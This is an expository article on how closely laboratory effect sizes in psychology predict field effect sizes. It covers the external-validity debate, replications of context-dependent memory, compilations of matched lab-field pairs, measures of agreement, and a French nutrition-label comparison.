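# How well laboratory effect sizes in psychology predict field effect sizes

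## Laboratory effects, field effects and the dispute over external validity

Psychologists often study the same question in the laboratory and in the field. A laboratory study takes place in a setting the researcher builds and controls, usually with participants who know they are being studied. A field study takes place where the behaviour ordinarily occurs, such as a workplace, a school or a shop. To find out how well laboratory effects predict field effects, researchers compare the two results across many questions and look at how closely they agree.

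Social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone, is a typical case. The average effect is d = 0.47 across 140 laboratory samples and d = 0.25 across 23 field samples. These form a matched pair, meaning a laboratory and a field effect size for the same relation between variables. Both effects are in the same direction, but the field effect is only about half as large. A manager relying on the laboratory average would correctly conclude that group work lowers effort, but would estimate the reduction at nearly twice its size in the field.

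### What the numbers measure

An effect size puts the strength of a relation on a common scale, so researchers can compare a study of folded envelopes with a study of written ideas. The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread. Suppose people working alone fold 100 envelopes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Then d = 0.47 means people in groups would fold about 91, and d = 0.25 means they would fold 95. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

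The other common measure is the correlation r, which runs from -1 to 1 and suits relations between two quantities, such as a hostility score and a count of fights. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so the loafing pair becomes r = 0.23 and r = 0.12. The general formula, given on the help page for the statistical function *d_to_r*, replaces the 4 with h = (n₁ + n₂ − 2)/n₁ + (n₁ + n₂ − 2)/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, h is about 10.9, and the same d of 0.47 becomes an r of 0.14.

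Methodologists also disagree about what the converted r should describe, as *Converting from d to r to z* explains. Some want the correlation between the outcome and group membership, while others want the correlation between the outcome and a continuous trait behind the grouping. So if a laboratory study splits students into high and low scorers on hostility, and a field study correlates the raw scores with fights, their effects may look more or less similar than they are.

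Each number in a matched pair usually comes from a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. In *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments*, a review of research on aggression, Anderson and Bushman (1997) weighted each d by the inverse of its variance, so in practice large samples counted for more. If one study finds d = 0.6 with 20 people per group and another finds d = 0.3 with 200 per group, the weighted average is 0.33, while a plain average would be 0.45.

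None of these figures measures how common a behaviour is. A level is how often or how much a behaviour occurs, and an effect is how much it changes when something else changes. One can vary without the other, as some invented figures show. Suppose researchers in three places count how many people help a stranger who has dropped a stack of papers.

| Setting | Help when alone | Help when others watch | Effect of onlookers |
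| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Railway station | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Office | 40% | 39% | −1 point |

The laboratory result predicts the effect at the station well but predicts the level of helping there poorly. At the office, the level of helping when alone matches the laboratory's exactly, but the effect has almost vanished. Even the match at the station depends on the scale, since 20 points is half of the laboratory's helpers and less than a third of the station's. As Anderson and Bushman note, laboratory researchers seldom try to estimate how common something is in a population. However well laboratory and field effects agree, nobody can estimate a city's assault rate from the shocks participants give in a laboratory.

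### The dispute

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in 1957. Internal validity is whether the treatment made a difference in the study itself, and external validity is how far that effect generalizes to other populations, settings and variables. The conventional view is that laboratory studies are strong on internal validity, because the experimenter randomly assigns people to conditions and keeps other factors constant, and that field studies are strong on external validity. Internal validity also comes first on this view, since there is little point in asking whether a result holds elsewhere if it does not hold in the original study.

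Persson and Wallin (2012), in *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity*, doubt that internal and external validity can be separated neatly. One of their cases is overconfidence, which experimenters study by asking participants questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and how sure they are of their answers. In the early experiments, participants' confidence was much higher than their accuracy. The gap disappeared when later researchers drew the questions at random from a representative set instead of using an unusually hard selection. The early result was internally valid in Campbell's narrow sense, because those questions did produce those answers. But the experimenters could not tell from inside the laboratory whether they had found a trait of human judgement or a property of their question list.

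Critics of laboratory research have usually complained more bluntly that its findings are artificial. They often target aggression research. In the standard procedure, which Arnold Buss introduced in 1961, a participant plays teacher to a "learner" who secretly works for the experimenter. The participant punishes each mistake with an electric shock, choosing its strength on a row of buttons, and the chosen strength is the measure of aggression. Assaults outside the laboratory more often arise from quarrels between people who know each other, and end in injury. In 1993 the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi advised researchers on violence to leave such laboratory findings out of their theories altogether. In memory research, Ulric Neisser had complained in 1978 that laboratory work neglected the questions that matter in practice.

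One defence of laboratory research compares psychology with other sciences. Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, asked readers to imagine chemistry without test tubes or astronomy with only the naked eye. The comparison is a fair defence of experimental control, but it does less to settle whether people who know they are in an experiment behave as they do elsewhere.

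Douglas Mook's 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity* argued that many experimenters don't intend to predict behavior outside the laboratory, so failing to predict it is not a fault. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, or to test a theory's prediction about special conditions that can be arranged in a laboratory. Artificiality can even strengthen a finding if the phenomenon appears under conditions that should suppress it. Some conditions are also worth creating even though they have no counterpart in ordinary life.

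Forty years later, Brauer and Kennedy (2023), in *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur*, accepted all this but objected to how social psychologists had used it. They agreed that Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments were valuable, even though hardly anyone is ordered to shock a stranger. But they worried that social psychology produces effects under favourable conditions and rarely checks whether those conditions arise outside the laboratory.

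Their main example is a 2009 experiment by Song and Schwarz, which used ten invented food additives and found that participants judged those with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful than those with easy names. Bahník and Vranka got the same result in 2017 with the same ten names, but with 50 new names from a standardized procedure they found no relation between pronunciation and perceived harm. They also found none for criminals, Syrian cities or beach resorts. Brauer and Kennedy add that the original analysis treated the ten names as the only names of interest. For conclusions about names in general, this raises the chance of a false positive to about 30%, compared with the usual standard of 5%.

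They conclude that showing that an effect does occur, with reasonable frequency in everyday life, is as much a scientific contribution as producing it for the first time. Drug research is their model: chemists find thousands of molecules that do something in a dish, and more than 99% prove useless in later tests. That percentage is no estimate for psychology, where researchers usually start from a theory or an everyday observation and do not screen candidates in bulk. But the argument does mark the limit of Mook's defence. It protects a single experiment whose author makes no claim about ordinary behaviour. Most psychological theories do make such claims, and a test under one narrow arrangement leaves them mostly untested. (A field study can be just as narrow, as Brauer and Kennedy point out, and a varied series of laboratory studies can be broad.)

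Anderson and Bushman defend the laboratory on different grounds from Mook. They think its findings should generalize as relations between concepts, even when the specific insults or aggressive acts differ. A playground insult that enrages a five-year-old will not affect a 35-year-old, but insults may increase aggression at both ages. The relation may also hold whether people aggress with electric shocks in the laboratory or with their fists outside it. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, had similarly argued that the meaning participants give to a situation matters more than its surface realism, and that whether results generalize is an empirical question.

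Unlike Mook's defence, this one could turn out to be wrong, because it implies that relations between concepts should carry over from the laboratory to the field. Researchers therefore have to test whether they do. After any mismatch, however, a defender can say that the two procedures never captured the same concept. Researchers can make that claim harder to defend by deciding which procedures belong together before they see the results.

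### One study, one phenomenon, one domain

The simplest way to test whether a laboratory finding holds in the field is to repeat the experiment somewhere natural. Early evidence that people remember best in the place where they learned came from very unusual laboratory settings. In one experiment, participants stood with their heads inside a box of flashing coloured lights, and two had to stop because of nausea. Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, tested the effect in open water near Oban in Scotland. Sixteen divers heard lists of 36 words, either on the shore or about 20 feet under water, and four minutes later wrote down what they could remember, either in the same place or in the other. Average recall was 13.5 words when learning and recall were both on land and 11.4 when both were under water. When the places differed, the averages were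 8.6 and 8.4. In a second experiment, divers who swam between learning and recall, both on land, did no worse than divers who stayed put, so the disruption of moving did not explain the result.

For decades this looked like a clear success for the laboratory finding. Then Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated the experiment with 16 divers and found no advantage for recalling words where they were learned. If anything, words learned under water were recalled better on land. Differences from the original experiment might matter, since Murre used a heated indoor pool 180 centimetres deep, ran all four conditions in about an hour and a half, and had a television crew present. In an addendum, Murre (2022) redid the statistics with a more suitable method and reached the same conclusion. Bibik, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *The Use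 of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley*, also failed to replicate the effect, using virtual environments in place of land and water.

Context-dependent recall is better supported than the result of the famous 1975 experiment. Murre regards the phenomenon as well established, with a typical d of around 0.25, whereas the averages and standard deviations from 1975 give a d of roughly 0.9. A single field study can thus find an effect in the same direction as the laboratory but of a very different size, or miss an effect that exists.

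Averaging across many studies avoids some of these problems. Anderson and Bushman found that the average effect of anonymity on aggression was d = 0.57 across 19 laboratory estimates and 0.47 across five field estimates, even though the procedures differed widely. In one laboratory study, women in hoods and large coats gave longer shocks than women with name tags. In one field study, convertible drivers with the top up honked more at a stalled car than those with the top down.

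A single phenomenon may be unrepresentative, so Anderson and Bushman extended the comparison to aggression as a whole. They examined eight variables, and six comparisons had both a laboratory and a field average. The number of estimates behind each average is in brackets. For violent media, this is the number of statistical tests, several of which can come from one study.

| Variable | Laboratory | Field |
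| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex and physical aggression (men higher) | d = 0.31 (37) | d = 0.40 (6) |
| Sex and verbal aggression (men higher) | d = 0.13 (18) | d = 0.03 (3) |
| Aggressive personality | r = 0.25 (11) | r = 0.42 (16) |
| Type A personality (competitive, hurried, hostile) | d = 0.34 (9) | d = 0.97 (3) |
| Violent media | d = 0.87 (586) | d = 0.42 (556) |
| Anonymity | d = 0.57 (19) | d = 0.47 (5) |

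Laboratory and field effects have the same direction in all six comparisons, but their sizes match less closely, and three of the differences are statistically significant. Anderson and Bushman had expected those three. Field studies of personality often compare violent offenders or abusive spouses with other people, and these groups differ more than college students do from one another. Laboratory studies of violent media use concentrated exposure and measure aggression soon afterwards.

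The field evidence on alcohol and provocation is of a different kind, mostly crime statistics. For example, about half of the assailants in violent crimes were drunk at the time. That figure cannot be turned into an effect without knowing how many people who attacked nobody were drunk at the same hours. The review also cites a regression on US crime data that does bear on the effect. It predicted 6% fewer assaults if drinking per head fell by 10%.

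Anderson and Bushman included temperature because they knew it would be the exception. In the field, violence rises with heat across years, seasons and regions. In the laboratory, 28 estimates averaged d = 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. They suspected that the procedure was responsible. In the usual game, two players trade punishments, and the urge to retaliate in kind may mask a weak influence like heat. Anderson and other colleagues then ran new experiments with an ambiguous provocation, no threat of retaliation and no way to leave the room. Uncomfortable heat now increased aggression, and so did cold, but only on the first trial. Changing the procedure was a sensible response to the mismatch, though the researchers had chosen the new conditions in order to find an effect.

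Even complete agreement between laboratory and field effects on aggression would have been weak evidence about leadership, memory or helping. Anderson and Bushman chose aggression partly because they worked on it, and they dropped seven of the fifteen variables on their first list, mostly because laboratory or field studies were lacking. Six comparisons are too few to establish whether the phenomena with the largest laboratory effects also have the largest field effects. They do not in this set, where violent media has the largest effect in the laboratory but Type A personality, which ranks fourth there, has the largest in the field. Researchers needed many more pairs from many domains to test whether the ranking holds in general, and a first compilation brought such pairs together in 1999.

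## Collecting matched pairs of laboratory and field effects

Compilers get most of their pairs from meta-analyses that report separate averages for the laboratory and field studies of a topic. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning*, from 2024, covers experiments in which people practise several movements, either in mixed order or one after another, and later take a test on a changed task. It supplies one matched pair, since the average advantage of mixed practice was d = 0.75 in 17 laboratory studies with 738 participants and d = 0.37 in 17 applied studies with 683 participants.

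A meta-analysis that gives only an overall average is no use for this purpose, because that average may not describe either setting. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* covers contracts in which workers lose money for falling short of a target instead of earning a bonus for reaching it. The overall gain in productivity is 0.16 standard deviations, but the average is 0.33 in laboratory experiments and 0.02 in field experiments.

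### Four compilations

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compiled the first set of matched pairs in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*. They took 38 pairs from 21 meta-analyses on subjects including aggression, helping, leadership and depression. The correlation between laboratory and field effect sizes across pairs (the lab-field correlation) was 0.73, so topics with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field.

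Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.64 with all pairs included and 0.71 without one extreme pair. The check is only partly independent, because Mitchell started from the articles the first team had found and added to them.

Vanhove and Harms (2015), in *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, covered only research on work. Across 203 pairs of laboratory and field effects, they found a correlation of 0.61, which they noted was weaker than earlier estimates from related fields. The average effect was r = 0.25 in the laboratory and r = 0.14 in the field.

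The fourth compilation came from political science. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, paired individual experiments instead of averages. The rank correlation between the lab and field effects, which compares only their order, was 0.73.

| Compilation | Where the pairs came from | Pairs | Lab-field correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
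| Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman | 21 meta-analyses, from 288 articles found; mostly social psychology | 38 | 0.73 |
| Mitchell | 82 meta-analyses, from over 1,100 papers found; all of psychology | 217 | 0.71 (0.64 with one extreme pair) |
| Vanhove and Harms | Meta-analyses of work-related relations | 203 | 0.61 |
| Coppock and Green | 12 pairings of randomized experiments, from about 80 papers found; economics and politics | 21 | 0.73 (rank correlation) |

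The four correlations are similar, but the results for industrial-organizational psychology, the psychology of work, differ widely. Mitchell's 72 pairs from this field correlated at 0.89, while Vanhove and Harms found a correlation of 0.61 using nearly three times as many pairs from much the same area. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so how each team chose its pairs matters.

### Searching for meta-analyses

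Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman searched four journals for articles described as meta-analyses or quantitative reviews. They weighted their choice of journals towards social psychology because the loudest critics of laboratory research had targeted that field. They found 288 articles and excluded those that were purely methodological, lacked separate laboratory and field figures, or overlapped with a more recent meta-analysis.

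Requiring separate laboratory and field averages excluded some relevant evidence. Two meta-analyses, one on whether attitudes predict behaviour and one on feedback and performance, had tested for a difference between laboratory and field and found no significant one. Neither reported the two averages needed for a pair, so the rule excluded two topics on which the settings seemed to agree.

Mitchell searched more widely. The main search was for abstracts in psychology, business, education, health and political science that combined a term for meta-analysis with a word such as "laboratory" or "simulated" and a word such as "field" or "realistic". Mitchell also checked additional journals and the reference lists of earlier surveys. Only about one paper in 13 yielded a usable pair. Two dissertations contributed six pairs, and most of the rest came from published articles.

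Neither search could include topics studied in only one setting, or too little for a meta-analysis. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman acknowledged that the remaining topics are usually successful ones, where theory and methods were good enough to sustain a line of research. A newly published laboratory effect has no such record and may not come from the same population as these 38 or 217 pairs.

### What counts as laboratory and field

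Besides ordinary laboratory and field studies, the first two compilations included comparisons of artificial with real groups and of hypothetical with real events. One of the 38 pairs concerns how similar people think the members of a group are to one another, with d = 0.43 for groups created by experimenters and 0.47 for existing groups. Another compares written, audio and video trials with live ones. Mitchell also included research on forgiveness that compared imagined wrongs with real ones.

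A loose rule brings in more topics, but the pairs no longer all measure the same thing. Asking people how they would react to an insult is different from insulting them in a laboratory, and one may predict the field effect when the other does not. Allowing imagined situations also let in the pair that Mitchell set aside as an outlier, which compared how the distance between people affects the permeability of a group's boundaries in imaginary and real groups. Including or excluding that one pair, out of 217, accounts for the whole difference between the correlations of 0.71 and 0.64.

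Compilers also depend on what the original meta-analysts meant by "field". *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* examines a meta-analysis of field studies on priming, in which words or pictures are supposed to activate a goal without people noticing. The meta-analysis never defined a field study, although the economists Glenn Harrison and John List had already published a detailed classification. Their classification runs from laboratory experiments to natural field experiments, in which people go about their ordinary business unaware of any study. A compiler who only copies the label "field" can't tell where on that scale a study belongs.

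The first compilation includes ten pairs on how depression relates to the way people explain good and bad outcomes, for instance by ability or luck. The field effects in these pairs came from hospitals. Hospital patients differ from the usual laboratory participants in much more than their surroundings, so these pairs compare different people at least as much as different settings.

Many field effects are also correlations rather than experimental results. At least 23 of the 38 pairs involve something about a person that no experimenter can assign, such as sex, age, race, personality or a habit of explaining failure in a certain way. The laboratory figure in these pairs is usually a correlation too. If the two figures agree, a relation between, say, personality and aggression appears in both places, but that doesn't show whether an intervention that worked in the laboratory will work in an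 office.

The same problem arises within single topics. *Peer effects on worker output in the laboratory generalize to the field* (Herbst and Mas, 2015) compared 11 laboratory and 23 field studies of how a co-worker's productivity affects a worker's own. On average, a worker's productivity rose by 0.12 units for each one-unit increase in the co-worker's, and the laboratory and field averages differed by only 0.04. But *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) notes that most of the field studies were not randomized experiments. Two colleagues may speed up together because a new machine arrived or a deadline was near. The close match is good evidence for the laboratory result only to the extent that the field researchers ruled out such causes.

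### Matching the variables

Once a meta-analysis qualifies, someone must decide whether its laboratory and field studies concern the same relation. In the first two compilations, the original meta-analysts had mostly decided this already, for example by grouping shocks in a laboratory with honking in traffic as aggression. This made it harder for the compilers to match variables to suit a conclusion, but it also meant that dozens of authors with different standards did the matching.

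The matching also determines how many pairs a topic contributes. One meta-analysis on depression supplied ten of the 38 pairs because it reported five kinds of explanation separately for good and bad outcomes. Another, on age and job training, supplied three, two of which concern the same relation between age and mastery of the training. In one of these two, the researchers had treated age as a continuous quantity, and the averages were −0.61 in the laboratory and −0.52 in the field. In the other, they had divided people into younger and older groups, and the averages were −0.96 in the laboratory and −0.38 in the field. The 38 pairs therefore probably represent something closer to 21 independent topics.

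Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman checked whether the repeated topics had produced their result. The correlation stayed at 0.73 when they kept only the two overall effects from the depression research, and it was 0.75 without the six pairs on sex differences. The result therefore does not depend on either group of pairs, though it is more uncertain than it would be with 38 unrelated pairs.

Even when their variables are well matched, laboratory and field studies can differ in other ways. Laboratory participants are often students, for instance, which could make the effects differ for reasons unrelated to the setting. Peterson (2001), in *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, used the same pairing method to compare students with other adults on 65 relationships from 30 meta-analyses. None of the four compilations can fully separate the effect of the setting from the effect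 of who participated.

### Choosing one field estimate

Some meta-analyses report several field averages for one laboratory average. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman sometimes combined the field averages. For sex differences in helping, for example, their single field average covers 36 samples on campus and 47 off campus. Combining gives a more stable estimate, but it mixes two settings in which the effect may differ.

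Mitchell instead picked the field condition least like the laboratory. In research on alcohol, for example, some experiments took place in an ordinary laboratory, some in a laboratory furnished as a bar, and some in the field. Mitchell paired the ordinary laboratory with the field and left the imitation bar out of the main analysis. Seventeen of the 82 meta-analyses had more than one field condition to choose from, and four had more than one laboratory condition. Choosing the least similar pair makes the test harder and provides a clear rule that does not depend on the results.

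The leftover estimates included a second field average for 42 pairs. It correlated at 0.68 with the laboratory average and at only 0.57 with the first field average. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this does not show that laboratory studies predict field results better than other field studies do. But the moderate agreement between the two field averages does undermine the idea that each topic has one true field effect, which a laboratory study either matches or doesn't. It also means that a laboratory study can hardly be expected to agree closely with both kinds of field study.

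### Putting the effects on one scale

Compilers then convert all the effects to a common measure. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman used d, and Mitchell used r. The choice matters little for effects the size of those found for social loafing or mixed practice, because the field effect is about half the laboratory effect on either scale.

The choice of sign matters more. "Men are more aggressive" and "women are less aggressive" are the same finding, but one gives a positive effect and the other a negative one. Reversing both signs in a pair doesn't change how well the two effects agree, but it can change the correlation across all the pairs. Recalculating the correlation from the first compilation's published averages gives about 0.72 with the signs as printed and about 0.56 if every relation is scored so that the laboratory effect is positive. With mixed signs, part of the correlation comes from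 laboratory and field effects agreeing on direction. Both figures are valid, so a reader comparing two compilations needs to know how each scored its relations.

The last item to record is the amount of evidence behind each average. In the first compilation, at least 18 of the 38 field averages rest on five samples or fewer, compared with two of the laboratory averages. The largest field effect, d = 1.35 for the extra time older people take to finish job training, comes from two samples, while the field average for sex and leadership style comes from 269. Both count equally in the correlation of 0.73. Mitchell published the number of effects and participants wherever the original authors had reported them, so others can weight the pairs differently or leave out those based on the least evidence.

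### Pairing two experiments instead of two literatures

Coppock and Green used a different method because they wanted to settle an argument in economics. Steven Levitt and John List had argued in 2007 that laboratory behaviour often fails to generalize, because participants know that someone is watching them and play for small stakes. Colin Camerer had replied with six close comparisons and concluded that results mostly do generalize. To assess the evidence systematically, Coppock and Green collected about 80 papers that discussed how laboratory and field results compare, then applied three filters.

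The compilers first kept only papers whose authors had named a specific laboratory experiment and a specific field experiment to compare. A field test of a well-known laboratory phenomenon qualified only if its authors had said which experiment they were following up. This limited the compilers' discretion, since the strength of the agreement could depend on which of many laboratory studies they chose for the comparison. They then excluded laboratory games that researchers had merely moved outside a university. Finally, they required both experiments to estimate the effect of a randomly assigned treatment, although they accepted some near-random procedures, such as assignment by day of arrival. Twelve pairs remained, including only two of Camerer's six.

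Coppock and Green's last filter removed studies that measured only the level of a behavior, because they wanted to know how people respond to a treatment. In a dictator game, for example, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Researchers can compare the average gift with charitable giving outside the laboratory, but even if the two levels match, the effects of a treatment on them could still differ.

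Their decision excludes research with much less encouraging results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same people play several games of this kind and then recorded how they behaved in the field. The games explained the field behaviour poorly, and the average correlation between game and field behaviour was only 0.14 in the earlier studies they reviewed. That figure is not comparable to 0.73 and does not contradict it, because it measures whether generous players are also generous elsewhere, whereas a compilation measures whether treatments with large effects in one setting have large effects in the other.

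The 12 pairings gave 21 treatment effects because some experiments had several treatment groups. Coppock and Green divided each effect by the standard deviation of the control group and compared ranks, because laboratory and field outcomes could be in units with no known conversion. In one pairing on competition, for example, the laboratory study measured how many mazes participants solved on a computer, and the field study measured how fast participants ran on a playground.

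The correlation is fairly stable when effects are removed from the set. Coppock and Green recalculated it after dropping every possible combination of up to ten effects (using random samples of combinations for the larger numbers), and the middle half of the results stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation is more sensitive to how many outcomes are included from a study of newspapers and political attitudes, which had 17. Using just one gives a correlation between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on which, while using all 17 gives 0.56. Coppock and Green argue, reasonably, that one study should not supply nearly half the data, but the first compilation let one meta-analysis supply more than a quarter.

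When a pair consists of two experiments, a reader can look up both and list every difference between them, which is impossible with averages over dozens of studies. Random assignment in both experiments also removes much of the doubt about whether the field effect is causal. But single experiments give less precise estimates than averages over a whole literature, where the quirks of individual studies tend to cancel out. The median group had 40 people in the laboratory and 37.5 in the field, so many of the effects are rough estimates.

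The paired experiments also differed in more than their setting. A study of bribery used Canadian students in the laboratory and temporary workers in Burkina Faso in the field. Another pairing compared hypothetical donations with real ones, and a third compared contributions from a sum of money with kilograms of oranges picked. Coppock and Green found no research team that had systematically varied one feature, such as the setting, while holding the others constant. Two experiments that differ in people, treatment and outcome may agree because none of those differences matters or because the differences offset one another, and it is impossible to tell which from one pair per topic.

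### Work since 2015

Nobody appears to have published another compilation across many topics since 2015. The closest later work, *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (Gandhi, Kiyawat and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It compares five field studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, with new experiments that use hypothetical scenarios. Each field study was paired with four styles of scenario, making 20 experiments with 16,114 participants. The scenarios nearly always predicted the direction of the field effect correctly, but their estimates of its size varied too widely for a cost-benefit analysis.

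Their design repairs one weakness of the earlier pairings. With four versions for each field result, researchers can see how much the answer depends on the way they wrote the scenario. It covers only hypothetical choices, though, and says little about laboratory experiments in which people actually do something. (A 2023 poster of the project, Gandhi, Kiyawat and colleagues' *Hypothetically Nudging*, had described the scenarios as "misleading"; the published title settles for "directional but noisy".)

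At the other extreme, *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, from 2026, pairs 40 effects within a single project. The effects link five personality traits to eight features of situations, such as duty or sociality, in a laboratory study and in a study of everyday life. The laboratory and everyday-life effects correlate at 0.89, and their average sizes are almost identical, at 0.095 and 0.089, although some effects involving duty and mating change sign. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks beside the first compilation's 0.73, because all 40 pairs come from the same two studies and involve the same traits and features of situations. Agreement could be poor for another topic.

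## Measuring agreement: correlation, size and direction

The compilers summarised their pairs mainly with a correlation, which measures only one kind of agreement. Researchers can also ask whether two effects have the same sign, how far apart they are, or how many times larger one is than the other. These measures often conflict, and participants in the dispute have sometimes switched between them from case to case. Coppock and Green point out that Camerer counted one pair of experiments as agreeing because the effects had the same sign, and another because the coefficients were similar. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) describes a framework by Egami and Hartman that separates whether an effect generalizes from whether its sign does.

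### Which question each measure answers

The least demanding measure is the share of laboratory-field pairs in which both effects have the same sign. It is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a practice helps or harms. But by this measure, effects of 0.01 and 0.90 agree, while effects of 0.01 and −0.01 disagree.

Some researchers also require both effects to be statistically significant. Coppock and Green object that this confuses effect size with sample size. An effect of d = 0.3 is not significant with 40 people per group but is highly significant with 1,000, so a small laboratory experiment and a large field experiment could find the same effect and still fail to meet this requirement. It is also unclear what to conclude when neither effect is significant.

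The ordinary (Pearson) correlation shows whether topics with above-average effects in the laboratory also have above-average effects in the field. With x for the laboratory effects, y for the field effects, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A pair of laboratory and field effects increases the numerator of r when both effects are above their respective averages or both are below. Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, r stays the same if every field effect is divided by ten or increased by 0.3.

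Coppock and Green used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the effects, so they did not have to convert mazes solved into running speed. Percentages would not have made the effects comparable, since a 10% improvement may be trivial in one activity and enormous in another. But a rank correlation is perfect whenever the laboratory and field effects are in the same order, even if their sizes differ greatly, as with laboratory effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and field effects of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32.

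The regression slope is how much the field effect rises, on average, when the laboratory effect is one unit larger. It equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the field effects and divided by that of the laboratory effects. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* gives the regression line as field effect = 0.639 × laboratory effect + 0.062, with both effects expressed as correlations. The predicted field effect is 0.38 for a laboratory effect of 0.50, and 0.13 for a laboratory effect of 0.10. Large laboratory effects therefore tend to be smaller in the field, and very small ones slightly larger.

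The mean difference measures whether one setting gives larger effects overall, and the standard deviation of the differences measures how much the gap varies across topics. A ratio is easy to grasp but unstable when effects are near zero. For example, effects of 0.10 and 0.01 differ by only 0.09, but one is ten times the other.

Three invented cases show how far these measures can diverge. In each, the laboratory effects for three topics are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60.

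| Field effects | Correlation | Slope | Mean difference (laboratory − field) | Ratio of averages | Same sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| −0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 2 of 3 |

The middle row has the closest match in average size, but the order of the topics in the laboratory is the exact reverse of their order in the field. The last row has a perfect correlation and a perfect slope, but a treatment that helps in the laboratory does harm in the field.

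### Four food labels in sixty supermarkets

A French study of nutrition labels produced nearly as sharp a conflict with real data. In 2016 French authorities were deciding which label to endorse for the front of food packages, and two research teams tested the same four candidates. Nutri-Score grades a product from A to E. Nutri-Couleurs gives figures for energy and nutrients such as sugar and salt, with traffic-light colours. Nutri-Repère gives similar figures with blue bars. SENS recommends how often to eat the product.

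Crosetto, Lacroix and colleagues (2019) ran the laboratory experiment with 691 people from the Grenoble area who did their household's grocery shopping. Participants chose two days' worth of food from a printed catalogue of 290 products. They then unexpectedly had to shop again, and for most of them the second catalogue had a label under every picture. Afterwards they had to buy some of the food in one of their two baskets, picked at random, so their choices had consequences.

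*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports the field trial, which took place in 60 supermarkets. The researchers tested each label in ten randomly chosen stores and left 20 stores without labels. Workers put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products. The researchers then analysed 1.67 million purchases by loyalty-card holders, comparing each shopper's purchases with those from the same weeks a year earlier. Both teams scored the baskets with the same British nutrition index, on which a lower score is healthier. The table gives the improvement in points.

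| Label | Laboratory | Supermarkets | Laboratory effect as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nutri-Score | 2.65 | 0.142 | 19 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 1.40 | 0.115 | 12 |
| Nutri-Repère | 1.02 | 0.024 | 43 |
| SENS | 0.81 | 0.062 | 13 |

The two sets of effects correlate at 0.82, and all four labels improved the average basket in both settings. The same two labels ranked first and second in both. But the laboratory effects were 17 times larger on average, and the regression slope is only about 0.05, so an extra point of improvement in the laboratory went with an extra 0.05 points in the supermarkets. In the laboratory group that never saw a label, the score changed by 0.12 points between the two baskets, apparently by chance, which is almost as much as the best label's effect in the supermarkets.

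Even the figure of 17 depends on how one calculates it. Dividing the average laboratory effect by the average field effect gives 17, but averaging the four ratios gives about 22, because Nutri-Repère's field effect is so close to zero. Converting to standard deviations, the usual way to deal with awkward scales, makes the gap larger. Dubois and colleagues put Nutri-Score's field effect at d = 0.02, using the spread of scores across products purchased. Dividing the laboratory effect by the spread of scores across whole baskets gives roughly 0.9, about 45 times as much. The two standard deviations are not equivalent, however, because a basket averages over many items, so scores vary less between baskets than between single products.

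The correlation is no firmer, since it rests on four points. If laboratory and field effects were unrelated and normally distributed, four pairs would still give a correlation of 0.82 or more about one time in eleven. None of the four field effects was significant at the 5% level. The correlation also depends on the outcome chosen. Dubois and colleagues also measured how often shoppers bought products from the healthiest third of each food category, and Nutri-Score raised these purchases by 14%. With this outcome, the four labels rank in the same order as in the laboratory, and the correlation is 0.99. The basket score is the fairer comparison because the laboratory team used it as well, but someone free to choose the outcome could have reported near-perfect agreement.

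Agreement on direction is lower when the results are split into smaller categories. The trial covered fresh prepared foods, pastries, breads and canned meals, which gives 16 combinations of label and food. In four of them, the estimated effect was in the wrong direction, towards less healthy baskets. These estimates are noisy, and the four reversals may all be due to chance. Even so, a compiler would record 100% agreement on direction with one pair per label, but 75% with one pair per label and food.

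Several differences between the studies could explain the gap in size. Crosetto and colleagues made the labels more prominent than they would be in a shop, because they wanted to measure the effect on people who had certainly seen and understood them. Their participants had shopped from the unlabelled catalogue shortly before and knew that researchers were watching. In the supermarkets, some manufacturers declined to take part, so many products had no label.

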